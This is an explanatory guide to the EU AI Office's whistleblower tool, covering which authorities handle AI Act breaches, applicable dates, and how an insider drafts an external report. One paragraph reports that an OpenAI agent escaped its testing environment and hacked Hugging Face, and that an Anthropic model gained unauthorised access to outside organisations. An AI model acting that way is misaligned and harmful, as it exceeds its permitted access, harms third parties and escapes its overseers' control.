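# The EU AI Office whistleblower tool and the authorities that receive reports of AI Act breaches

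## What is the AI Office whistleblower tool, and why was it created?

The AI Act Whistleblower Tool (the "AI Office tool") is an online channel through which people who work for or with AI companies can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, runs the tool. It opened on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025).

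Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold their names. Officials can use an encrypted inbox to ask anonymous whistleblowers questions, and whistleblowers can use it to reply and follow the progress of their reports, according to the European Commission's page on the tool.

The tool is for insiders. The Commission's launch FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), listed current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders, and members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory bodies. Someone who only uses a company's chatbot is not on that list. The Commission has a separate complaints tool, which lets any person or organisation complain about certain AI systems, but not anonymously. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central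 bank, Latvijas Banka, describes both tools.

### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly regulates uses of AI, based on their risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. "High-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are legal but must meet certain requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules. The Act places no requirements on the remaining AI systems, which were estimated to be 85% of the total when the Commission was preparing its proposal, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

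A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, and most of what makes the AI Office tool interesting comes from these rules. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A large language model is the usual example. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is an AI system that contains a GPT model.

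The law also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses a system in its own work. Suppose one company trains a large language model, a software firm uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys the program to choose its cashiers. The first company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the supermarket chain is a deployer. An employee at any of the three might come across a breach, but the companies have different duties, and the authority that should receive the report may also differ.

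The AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, those that match or exceed the best on record. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. As a rough test, the Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. This threshold is contested. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. Their statement accompanies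 *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that chapter by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

The amending law of July 2026 did not change these definitions, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### The supervisors, and what an external report is

The AI Office is legally a function of the European Commission, and references to it in the AI Act mean the Commission. A person who reports to the AI Office is reporting to the EU's executive, not to an independent regulator. The office supervises general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems, and its supervision of those systems has been wider since July 2026.

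Market surveillance authorities supervise most of the rest. These national bodies check whether products on the market comply with EU rules, and under the AI Act they also check AI systems. In the example above, such an authority would ordinarily supervise the program that ranks job applicants, while the AI Office would supervise the language model underneath it.

The Whistleblower Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, is older than the AI Act and covers much more than AI. It forbids employers from punishing people who report certain breaches of EU law that they learned of through their work. Punishment includes dismissal, demotion, pay cuts and harassment, and the employer has to prove that any such step had nothing to do with the report. A worker can make an internal report within the organisation, an external report to a public authority, or a public disclosure to the press or the public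 at large. Koivula and Koch stress in their guide to the directive for people in AI that a worker may choose freely between the first two and need not wait for the company's own process to finish. Public disclosure is protected only under narrower conditions, for instance when an authority has failed to act on an earlier report.

A report through the AI Office tool is an external report in this sense. Whether the directive protects the person reporting depends on what the report is about. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces the article and the corresponding recital.

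The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Koivula and Koch therefore consider it unclear whether someone who reports a risk arising solely from a company's internal use of a model would qualify for protection. For example, an engineer at a leading AI company might not be protected when reporting concerns about a system that colleagues use every day but that has not been released to customers.

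### Why a regulator wants insiders

Most of what the AI Act requires of model providers takes place inside the company. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model (except some open-source ones) to write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to give this to the AI Office on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

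The company both does this work and writes the account of it. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments by which providers can show that they comply, adds more documents written by companies. Signatories write a safety framework that describes how they will judge and limit risks, and they notify the AI Office of it. They also send the office a report on each model around the time of its release. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* likens these reports to system cards, the summaries of tests that AI companies already publish with their models. Officials therefore receive many documents, but companies write nearly all of them about their own work.

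A company might run twelve tests of whether its new model can help an amateur break into computer networks, then report only the eleven with reassuring results to the AI Office. An official reading the report would find nothing wrong, because it contains no false statements. But the engineer who ran the twelfth test would know that it exists, when it took place and where the results are stored.

This need not be fraud, since the team may have thought, perhaps correctly, that the twelfth test was faulty. A whistleblower's report is a lead, not a finding, and the directive allows for this by protecting reporters who have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, even if an investigation finds no breach. With such a lead, the AI Office can ask for one particular set of results. The official in the example has no lead and can only ask whether the company's report is complete, and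 the company will presumably answer that it is.

The Commission gives much the same reason. Its launch FAQ told people connected to model providers that they "may be among the first to notice potential breaches of the law". Koivula and Koch add that AI moves too fast for regulation to keep up easily, so policymakers work with limited information and insiders can fill part of the gap. As evidence that this works they cite the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has enabled the recovery of over $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. The figure is impressive, but it comes from financial regulation, an older field with well-worn rules about what counts as a violation, so it is only modest evidence about AI. (Koch also founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, and so has a stake in the answer.)

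Better evidence that companies' own documents leave regulators without enough information came in the autumn of 2026, when the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had first reviewed documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. In both cases, officials at least knew that something had happened and could ask for more. Insiders can add the most when a company leaves out something that nobody outside suspects,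 because officials then don't know to ask about it.

In their statement of 10 July 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter gave whistleblower protection as an example of a gap in the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. They recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel, with anonymous communication and some effort to publicise it. They also wanted its users to have the same rights as people who report to national authorities, including deadlines for a response, the option of going public and clarity about trade secrets. The tool that opened four and a half months later offers anonymity, but it could not provide equal rights, and reporters had to wait for those.

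### The order of events

The law arrived in stages, and the tool opened between two of them.

- 2 August 2025: the duties of general-purpose AI model providers start to apply. For models that were on the market before this date, the Act applies only from 2 August 2027, which narrows what an insider can usefully report about older models.
- 19 November 2025: the Commission publishes its Digital Omnibus package, a set of proposals to amend EU digital law, including the AI Act.
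- 24 November 2025: the AI Office opens the tool.
- 27 July 2026: the part of the package that concerns AI enters into force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, three days after its publication, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records. This is the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postpones the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and it expands the AI Office's enforcement powers, a change that CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* treats as central.
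- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). On the same day the Whistleblower Directive begins to cover breaches of the AI Act explicitly, although Koivula and Koch had warned that national laws might lag behind.
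- 24 August 2026: the AI Office sends model providers its first formal requests for information, a date that comes from Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

For a little over eight months, insiders could send the AI Office evidence against a model provider, but the office could not open a formal investigation or fine the provider. Early reports may still have been useful, since they could show officials what to ask for once the office gained those powers, but the people who sent them took their risk when the office could do least in response.

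The tool offered encryption and a promise of confidentiality, but the Commission warned that anyone who used it before 2 August 2026 would have no legal protection if an employer retaliated over a broken non-disclosure agreement. However, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that whistleblowers could in certain cases rely on existing EU law if their report also touched a field the EU's whistleblower directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

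## Which authority is competent for which breach?

Which authority supervises a breach of the AI Act depends more on who built the model, who built the system and who uses it than on what went wrong. For example, if a chatbot fails to tell people that they are talking to a machine, the AI Office handles the breach when the same company made both the chatbot and its model. If different companies made them, a national authority usually handles it. Anyone reporting a breach also has to check whether the relevant rule applies yet, because much of the Act does not.

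### General-purpose models

Competence is simplest to establish for general-purpose models. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the chapter on these models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows. French officials therefore cannot fine Mistral, a model developer based in Paris, for documenting its models badly. They can ask the Commission to use its powers, but only where this is necessary and proportionate for their own tasks under the Act.

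A national authority investigating a high-risk system may need information about the model it contains. If the authority cannot get that information and so cannot finish its investigation, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. The office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. An insider at the firm that built the system can therefore make a useful report to a national authority without knowing much about the model.

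### AI systems under the new Article 75(1)

Systems are harder, and the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the rule for them. Previously, the AI Office could supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model, but Article 75(1) did not call this power exclusive. The new version, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes the office "exclusively competent" for two kinds of system:

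- **Same-developer systems.** These are based on a general-purpose model, and the same provider developed both the model and the system, or two providers within the same undertaking did. An undertaking in EU law is an economic unit that can contain several companies, so a developer cannot escape the AI Office by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary.
- **Platform systems.** These are AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), or that are themselves such a platform or search engine. It doesn't matter who made the model, or whether the system uses a general-purpose model at all.

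The designated services include Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn, Amazon's store, Google Search and Bing, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

The AI Office has exclusive competence over the providers of these systems, but over deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking. PPC Land points out that an advertiser running campaigns on a large platform therefore remains under its national regulator, even though the AI Office supervises the platform's own advertising tools.

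In the earlier example of the program that ranks job applicants, a national authority supervises both the software firm and the supermarket chain. If the software firm were a subsidiary of the model's developer, the AI Office would supervise the program, but the national authority would still supervise the supermarket chain. An employee who wants to report the program therefore has to know which model it uses and who owns the firm that made the program. Most employees can probably find this out.

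### The four exceptions

National authorities keep some same-developer systems. The exceptions are:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices and machinery;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply (point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses);
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
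- systems for the administration of justice.

The legislators' explanation is that responsibility should stay with national authorities in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervisor.

None of these exceptions applies to platform systems. Suppose a designated online marketplace owns a licensed lender, which scores shoppers for credit at the checkout. A financial supervisor would normally oversee a lender's credit scoring, but this system is part of a very large platform, so the wording of Article 75(1) makes the AI Office its only supervisor. The financial supervisor could object that Article 74(6) gives it responsibility for financial institutions' systems and makes no exception for platforms. The word "exclusively" in Article 75(1) probably defeats that objection, but the text could be clearer.

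The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions. Read literally, this condition would leave police and border authorities with no exception, which the legislators can hardly have intended. It makes more sense to apply the condition to financial institutions alone, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, does in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The choice of reading makes little practical difference, because the exception matters only when an authority's system would otherwise count as a same-developer system, and few police forces train their own general-purpose models.

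The exception depends on who provides the system. If a police force buys a system from the company that developed the underlying model, the company is the provider, so the exception does not apply. The AI Office supervises the company, and a national authority supervises the police force's use of the system. The same applies to a bank that buys a credit-scoring system from a model developer.

Official summaries of the exceptions are unreliable, and someone who relies on them could send a report to the wrong authority. The AI Office's page for its complaints tool omits the exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions, as PPC Land noticed. AKOS omits critical infrastructure, and it describes the police exception as covering systems that the authorities use rather than systems they provide.

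### Which national authority?

Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, and many will have several. A state must name one of them as its single point of contact. For some sectors, the Act also determines which kind of body supervises.

For high-risk systems in products such as medical devices, the competent authority is normally the one that already checks those products. For high-risk systems that financial institutions offer or use in direct connection with financial services, it is the national financial supervisor. Member states may choose another authority in either case, provided they ensure coordination.

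Member states have less freedom to choose the authority for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes. They must choose a data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions. The likely reason is that the state often uses these systems, and a supervisor that answered to the interior ministry would be badly placed to investigate a police force.

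The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises EU institutions, bodies and agencies, except the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. It can also fine them under certain conditions, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The amending law left oversight of these institutions' AI systems with the EDPS rather than moving it to the AI Office, as its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) confirm.

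Only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in products covered by Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery into that section. The Commission must instead write requirements equivalent to the Act's into the EU's machinery law, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028. Someone who discovers that a factory robot's safety software is unreliable should therefore look first to machinery law.

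Some AI falls outside the Act, so no authority is competent under it. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems and models made solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

### Does the duty apply yet?

A report can reach the right authority and still describe something that the AI Act does not yet forbid.

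Most of the prohibited practices have been illegal since 2 February 2025. Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. They require, among other things, that chatbots disclose that they are not human and that deepfakes carry clear labels, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement AI Act* explains.

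Two further changes took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers whose systems generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must mark that output in a machine-readable way, even if the system was on the market before August. The delay until December did not apply to the chatbot rule. The Act also now bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

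Insiders can help prove breaches of these new bans. A provider breaches them if it intends a system to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. An outsider can show that an image generator produced an illegal picture, but an employee may be able to show that colleagues had reproduced the problem many times and that management had rejected a filter. The employee would report to the AI Office if the company built the generator on its own general-purpose model, and ordinarily to a national authority if it used another company's model.

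The duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality and human oversight, do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Until these duties apply, an insider with evidence that a hiring tool discriminates may have a stronger case under equality or data protection law than under the AI Act.

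Some high-risk systems may not have to comply even after the new dates. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawful sale before the date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool that went on sale in 2026 and never changed significantly could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. AI products change often, so many may soon lose the exemption. A dispute about an old tool will then begin with whether its latest update was significant, which the people who wrote the update are well placed to know.

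### Seven cases

The following table applies these rules to seven cases as of December 2026.

| Suspected breach | Provision | Does it apply now? | Who should receive the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer of a model with systemic risk withholds an evaluation from the AI Office | Articles 53 and 55 | Yes, but only from 2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | AI Office |
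| A model developer's own chatbot does not disclose that it is AI | Article 50(1) | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| A start-up never checks its hiring tool, built on another firm's model, for bias | Article 10; Annex III, point 4 | No, from 2 December 2027 | National market surveillance authority |
| An employer uses AI to read its workers' emotions | Article 5(1)(f) | Yes, since 2 February 2025 | National market surveillance authority |
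| A very large platform's recommender manipulates users and causes significant harm | Article 5(1)(a) | Yes, since 2 February 2025 | AI Office |
| A bank's own credit-scoring system lacks human oversight | Article 14; Annex III, point 5 | No, from 2 December 2027 | National financial supervisor |
| An EU agency's own chatbot does not disclose that it is AI | Article 50(1) | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | EDPS |

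Some of these cases are less tidy than a table makes them look.

It is clear which authority should receive a report about the withheld evaluation, but it may not be clear that withholding it was a breach. A company that left a test out of its documentation because it thought the test was faulty might argue that it had nothing to document. The case for a breach is stronger if the AI Office had asked for all the results, because the Act allows fines for giving incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

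The workplace case can involve two supervisors. The ban covers emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and binds both the company that sells the system and the employer that uses it. If the seller built the system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the seller, while a national authority supervises the employer. A worker who only knows how the employer uses the system should therefore report to the national authority, while someone at the seller who knows that it markets the system for monitoring staff should report to the AI Office.

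The recommender is the hardest of the seven. The Act does not treat recommender systems as high-risk merely because they rank posts or videos, so a report has to allege a breach of one of the prohibitions or of another specific duty. Most worries about recommenders, such as that they push harmful videos to teenagers, fit better under the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce such risks. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI call the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI on these platforms. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

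The law under which a whistleblower reports may affect how officials can use the evidence. According to the same recital, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. It is unclear whether this covers documents a whistleblower sends voluntarily. A platform employee whose evidence bears on both laws would therefore be wise to make two reports, since the Commission has a separate whistleblower tool for the DSA.

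### The AI Office's three channels

When the AI Office is the right authority, there are still three ways to approach it. Its whistleblower tool is for insiders, and the other two channels are for complaints under Article 85 and Article 89(2) of the Act.

| Channel | Who may use it? | What may it concern? | Can it be anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office tool | People with a professional connection to the companies concerned | General-purpose models, and AI systems within the AI Office's remit | Yes |
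| Article 85 complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence | No |
| Article 89(2) channel | Downstream providers, meaning companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by model providers | No |

The AI Office tool is the only one of the three that covers both models and systems. At launch, the Commission asked mainly for information about the internal practices of model providers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page now also invites reports from people connected to providers of systems within the office's enforcement remit. Latvijas Banka adds deployers of such systems, but the AI Office supervises only deployers that are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider.

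The Article 85 tool suits outsiders, such as a consumer group or a customer who uses a model developer's chatbot. They must name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged breach in detail. According to the European Commission's page on the tool, they may not use it to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the main duties of model providers.

The Article 89(2) channel covers exactly those articles, but only downstream providers can use it. The start-up with the hiring tool could use it if the model's developer refused to supply technical information the Act entitles the start-up to. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to explain why they qualify as downstream providers, give reasons for their complaint and email a signed form.

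Complaining about a supplier in this way has a price. PPC Land notes that the Commission keeps the complainant's personal data for ten years after closing the file, and that the company complained about can get access to the file to defend itself. A start-up that depends on one model may well prefer to stay quiet. One of its engineers might be able to use the AI Office tool instead. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) takes the view that anyone who learned of a breach in a professional context may use it, including contractors and suppliers. (AIWI is Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative.)

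The three channels leave a gap for outside researchers. A university researcher with no professional link to a model's developer might test the published model and find strong evidence that the developer ignored a serious risk. She cannot use the channels for insiders or downstream providers, and the complaints tool, though open to everyone, excludes the articles relevant to her evidence. She can still publish her findings or write to the AI Office, which may investigate on its own initiative, but she has no formal channel for the complaint. This seems strange, given that outside researchers find many of the known faults in AI models.

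### Reports sent to the wrong place

A person who uses the AI Office tool should hear within 14 working days whether the office is competent, according to Pingen. If it is not, AIWI explains, the office refers the report to an appropriate channel in a member state, but it needs the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. Employees who are unsure whether the tool is the right one can ask the office for advice first. AIWI helped draft the channel's policies, but it cautions that it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

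The complaint channels have slightly different rules. If a complaint made through the Article 85 tool is outside the AI Office's remit, the office tells the complainant and may refer the complaint to a national authority, but only with the complainant's prior consent. For downstream providers, the Commission promises on its page only to tell them if their complaint is outside the remit or ineligible. That channel's privacy statement allows the Commission to pass information to another authority where this is "legally permissible". PPC Land observes that this is not the same standard as consent.

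Mistakes in the other direction can take longer to fix. Under the Whistleblower Directive, a national authority that receives a report outside its competence must send it securely to the competent authority within a reasonable time and tell the whistleblower it has done so. How well this works depends partly on how each country receives reports.

The Digital Omnibus on AI added a more formal procedure for national authorities to ask the AI Office to pursue a case. If an authority has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach involving a system under the office's exclusive competence, it can send a reasoned request through its single point of contact. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions at issue. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, but it need only state whether it intends to use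 its powers, or why it will not. For general-purpose models, Article 88 lets national authorities make a similar request but sets no deadline for an answer.

A whistleblower who is confident that a case belongs to the AI Office therefore has good reason to write to it directly. AIWI says that people with reasonable grounds for their suspicions can keep the directive's protection even if the AI Office turns out to be the wrong recipient, though the details depend on the law of the country where they are employed.

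## What happens to a report sent through the tool?

The engineer who ran the twelfth test suspects that her company committed a breach by leaving that test out of its report to the AI Office. The company released the model in July 2026, so its duties as a provider already apply. On 1 September 2026 she opens the AI Office tool.

### Who may file a report?

The engineer is the easiest case because she is an employee. It is less clear whether the tool is open to people at other firms, such as a contractor who attacks the model before release to find its weaknesses, or a supplier of training data. The list in the Commission's launch FAQ did not mention suppliers, but AIWI includes them because the Whistleblower Directive does. As Koivula and Koch explain, the directive also protects volunteers, trainees and job applicants. It covers colleagues who help with a report and relatives who might suffer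 for it, too. It does not protect organisations that help, because only individuals count as helpers.

Being able to use the tool does not guarantee legal protection, especially outside the EU. Many leading model developers are American, so many potential whistleblowers work in California. They can use the tool, as both AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* point out, but EU law will not protect them from their employers.

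Exactly who is protected is a little unclear. According to Koivula and Koch, the directive protects people who are based in the EU or have an EU contract, whatever their citizenship. AIWI mentions only people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer who works in Paris under a Californian contract is therefore protected according to Koivula and Koch, but perhaps not according to AIWI, and would be wise to ask a lawyer before filing.

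AIWI suggests that American staff might instead get protection through the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. That requires a separate procedure, and many reports would not meet the condition. For example, a company that leaves a test out of a document for a European regulator may not have misled its shareholders.

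People do report to foreign regulators. AIWI notes that 20% of the SEC's whistleblower rewards in 2021 went to people outside the US. But the SEC pays for successful tips and the AI Office does not, so the figure is weak evidence about how many people in California will report to the AI Office.

### What may the report concern?

At launch, the Commission gave two slightly different descriptions of what people could report through the tool. In the version AIWI quotes, it welcomed information about model providers' internal practices that might breach the AI Act, and also about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". On its face, this wording includes conduct that breaks no law. Blueprint for Free Speech, which campaigns for whistleblowers, took it to cover the internal governance of AI companies. However, in the statement quoted in Law Society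 Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), the Commission referred to "potential violations of the law" that could endanger the same three things. That version covers dangerous conduct only if it may also break the law.

The European Commission's current page invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations to the AI Act". The word "other" implies that the harmful practices are violations too, so the page now covers only violations. Latvijas Banka still describes the tool more broadly, listing "harmful practices or suspected infringements" among the things it covers.

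The tool now covers a wider range of companies than it did at launch. The launch FAQ addressed people connected to "an AI model provider", while the current page adds people connected to providers of AI systems within the AI Office's enforcement remit. The Commission last updated that page on 31 July 2026, according to PPC Land, four days after the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. The new law may not explain the new wording, because Pingen had already written in January that the tool was for people connected to providers of models "or certain AI systems", and the AI Office could supervise some systems even under the original Act. But the law clearly increased the number of systems the phrase includes. For example, the tool now covers people who work on the recommender system of a very large platform, who had no obvious place in it at launch.

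It is less certain whether people connected only to deployers may use the tool. The tool's page mentions only providers, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page describes the whistleblower channel as open to people connected to "AI providers or deployers". A national authority will usually be the right recipient for a report from a deployer's employee anyway.

The tool therefore now covers more companies than it did at launch, but probably a narrower range of conduct. Whistleblowers lose less from this narrowing than it might seem, because the AI Office can only enforce the AI Act, however worrying a lawful practice may be, and the directive only protects people who report breaches. Koivula and Koch note that these breaches include attempts to get around the letter of the law.

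Halving a safety team does not in itself breach the AI Act, so an employee who reports a company's plan to do so as a danger to public trust gives the AI Office little to act on. If the cuts mean that nobody will carry out the risk assessments Article 55 requires for the company's most capable model, the employee can report that instead.

### Getting advice first

The engineer needs reasonable grounds for her report, not proof. Even so, it can be hard to tell whether a missing test is a breach, a disagreement about method or an oversight that somebody will soon correct.

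Some people will want to discuss their concern before they approach a regulator. AIWI runs a service for this called Third Opinion. An insider submits questions anonymously, without disclosing confidential information, and AIWI puts together a panel of experts to answer them. Another organisation, Psst, lets people deposit encrypted information in a digital safe. They can ask for free legal advice, or choose to hear from Psst only if somebody else raises a similar concern. That last option would suit an engineer who knows only that her own test, the twelfth, is missing but suspects that others are too.

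AIWI advises insiders to talk to a lawyer before they report, and it connects them with lawyers who work for free. AIWI has an interest in recommending its own services, but the advice seems sound because a lawyer can tell the engineer which country's law governs her protection. She can't learn this from the form.

### Filling in the form

A whistleblower can write in any of the EU's 24 official languages and attach material in "any relevant format", in the Commission's words, quoted by the Law Society Gazette. This material could include test results, emails, screenshots or a recording of a meeting. The tool has a built-in translation mechanism, according to Agence Europe. English may still be the safer choice if a report depends on exact technical terms, because the company's documents are probably in English and officials will have to compare them with the report.

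The European Commission expects a downstream provider's complaint to contain enough information for officials to assess the alleged breach. This requirement does not bind whistleblowers, but officials will need much the same information from them. Koivula and Koch recommend a chronological account with dates, including any attempts to raise the problem inside the company. They also advise people to name the rule they think the company broke and to stick to facts.

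The table applies this advice to the engineer's case.

| Element | A version that is hard to use | A version that officials can check |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | "The company is hiding risks." | Article 53 (documentation of tests and their results) and Article 55 (evaluation of models with systemic risk) |
| Model | "Our new model" | The version released on 14 July 2026, and the earlier internal version that the team tested |
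| Dates | "Some time before the launch" | The test ran from 3 to 5 June; the company sent its report to the AI Office on 10 July |
| Documents | "There are emails about it." | The results file, its name and location, and the original list of twelve planned tests |
| What she saw | "Management buried the result." | "I ran the test and saw the result. I was not in the meeting about the report." |
| What she infers | Not separated from the rest | "I think they left it out because of the result, since nobody told me of any fault in the test." |

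The model version matters because developers often change a model between testing and release, and again afterwards, without changing its name. If the engineer tested a June version and the company then retrained the model, the company could say that the result no longer applied to its product. That may be true or just an excuse, but an official who knows about both versions can at least ask whether anybody repeated the test.

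Dates help to settle whether a duty applied at all, and they show the order of events. It would matter a great deal whether the team declared the test faulty before or after it saw the result.

The last two rows protect the credibility of the engineer's report. She knows that the test exists and that the company's report does not mention it, but she does not know why. If she writes that her managers concealed the result, and the company then produces an email in which a colleague explains a real flaw in the test, officials may start to doubt the things she did see. If she instead presents the motive as a guess, the email affects only that guess and does not discredit the rest of her report.

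She also has to decide how much to attach. Koivula and Koch explain that the directive lets people disclose trade secrets only when this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. The results of the twelfth test would probably meet that standard, but the model's source code almost certainly would not, because nobody needs it to establish that a test is missing. They also warn that improperly removing or deleting files can undermine a whistleblower's protection. A file's exact name and location may sometimes be nearly as useful as the file itself, because the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model providers since August 2026.

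Precise details can help a company identify an anonymous reporter. If only three people worked on a test, its dates alone would narrow the company's search to those three.

### From receipt to feedback

Three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI's account of the tool at its launch. The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Having a small team limits how many people see who wrote each report, but the team could fall behind if many reports arrived at once, or if a few came with hundreds of pages of test logs. The three would presumably need help from colleagues to judge a technical report.

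The AI Office has committed itself to a timetable. For a report filed on Tuesday 1 September 2026, it produces these dates, counting from the day of filing:

| Message | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 7 days (AIWI) or 7 working days (Pingen) | 8 or 10 September 2026 |
| Whether the AI Office is competent | 14 working days | 21 September 2026 |
| Feedback in an ordinary case | 3 months | 1 December 2026 |
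| Feedback in an exceptional case | 6 months | 1 March 2027 |

AIWI and Pingen disagree about whether the AI Office acknowledges a report within seven days or, as Pingen has it, seven working days. The two-day difference matters little in practice, but the directive gives national authorities seven days, so if Pingen is right, the AI Office has allowed itself slightly longer than the standard it adopted. The feedback dates could also fall a little later if the AI Office counts from its acknowledgement instead of from the filing. On competence, the AI Office has gone further than the directive, which only requires an authority to pass on a misdirected report within a reasonable time.

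The acknowledgement only confirms that the engineer's report has arrived. The second message should be simple in her case because only the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

After that, if she has not given her name or an address, officials can reach her only through the secure inbox, so she has to keep checking it. They might ask which version of the model she tested, or whether anyone else has a copy of the results. Her reply could let the AI Office ask the company for a specific file. If she never checks the inbox, officials have to work with what she wrote on 1 September, including any gaps she could easily have filled.

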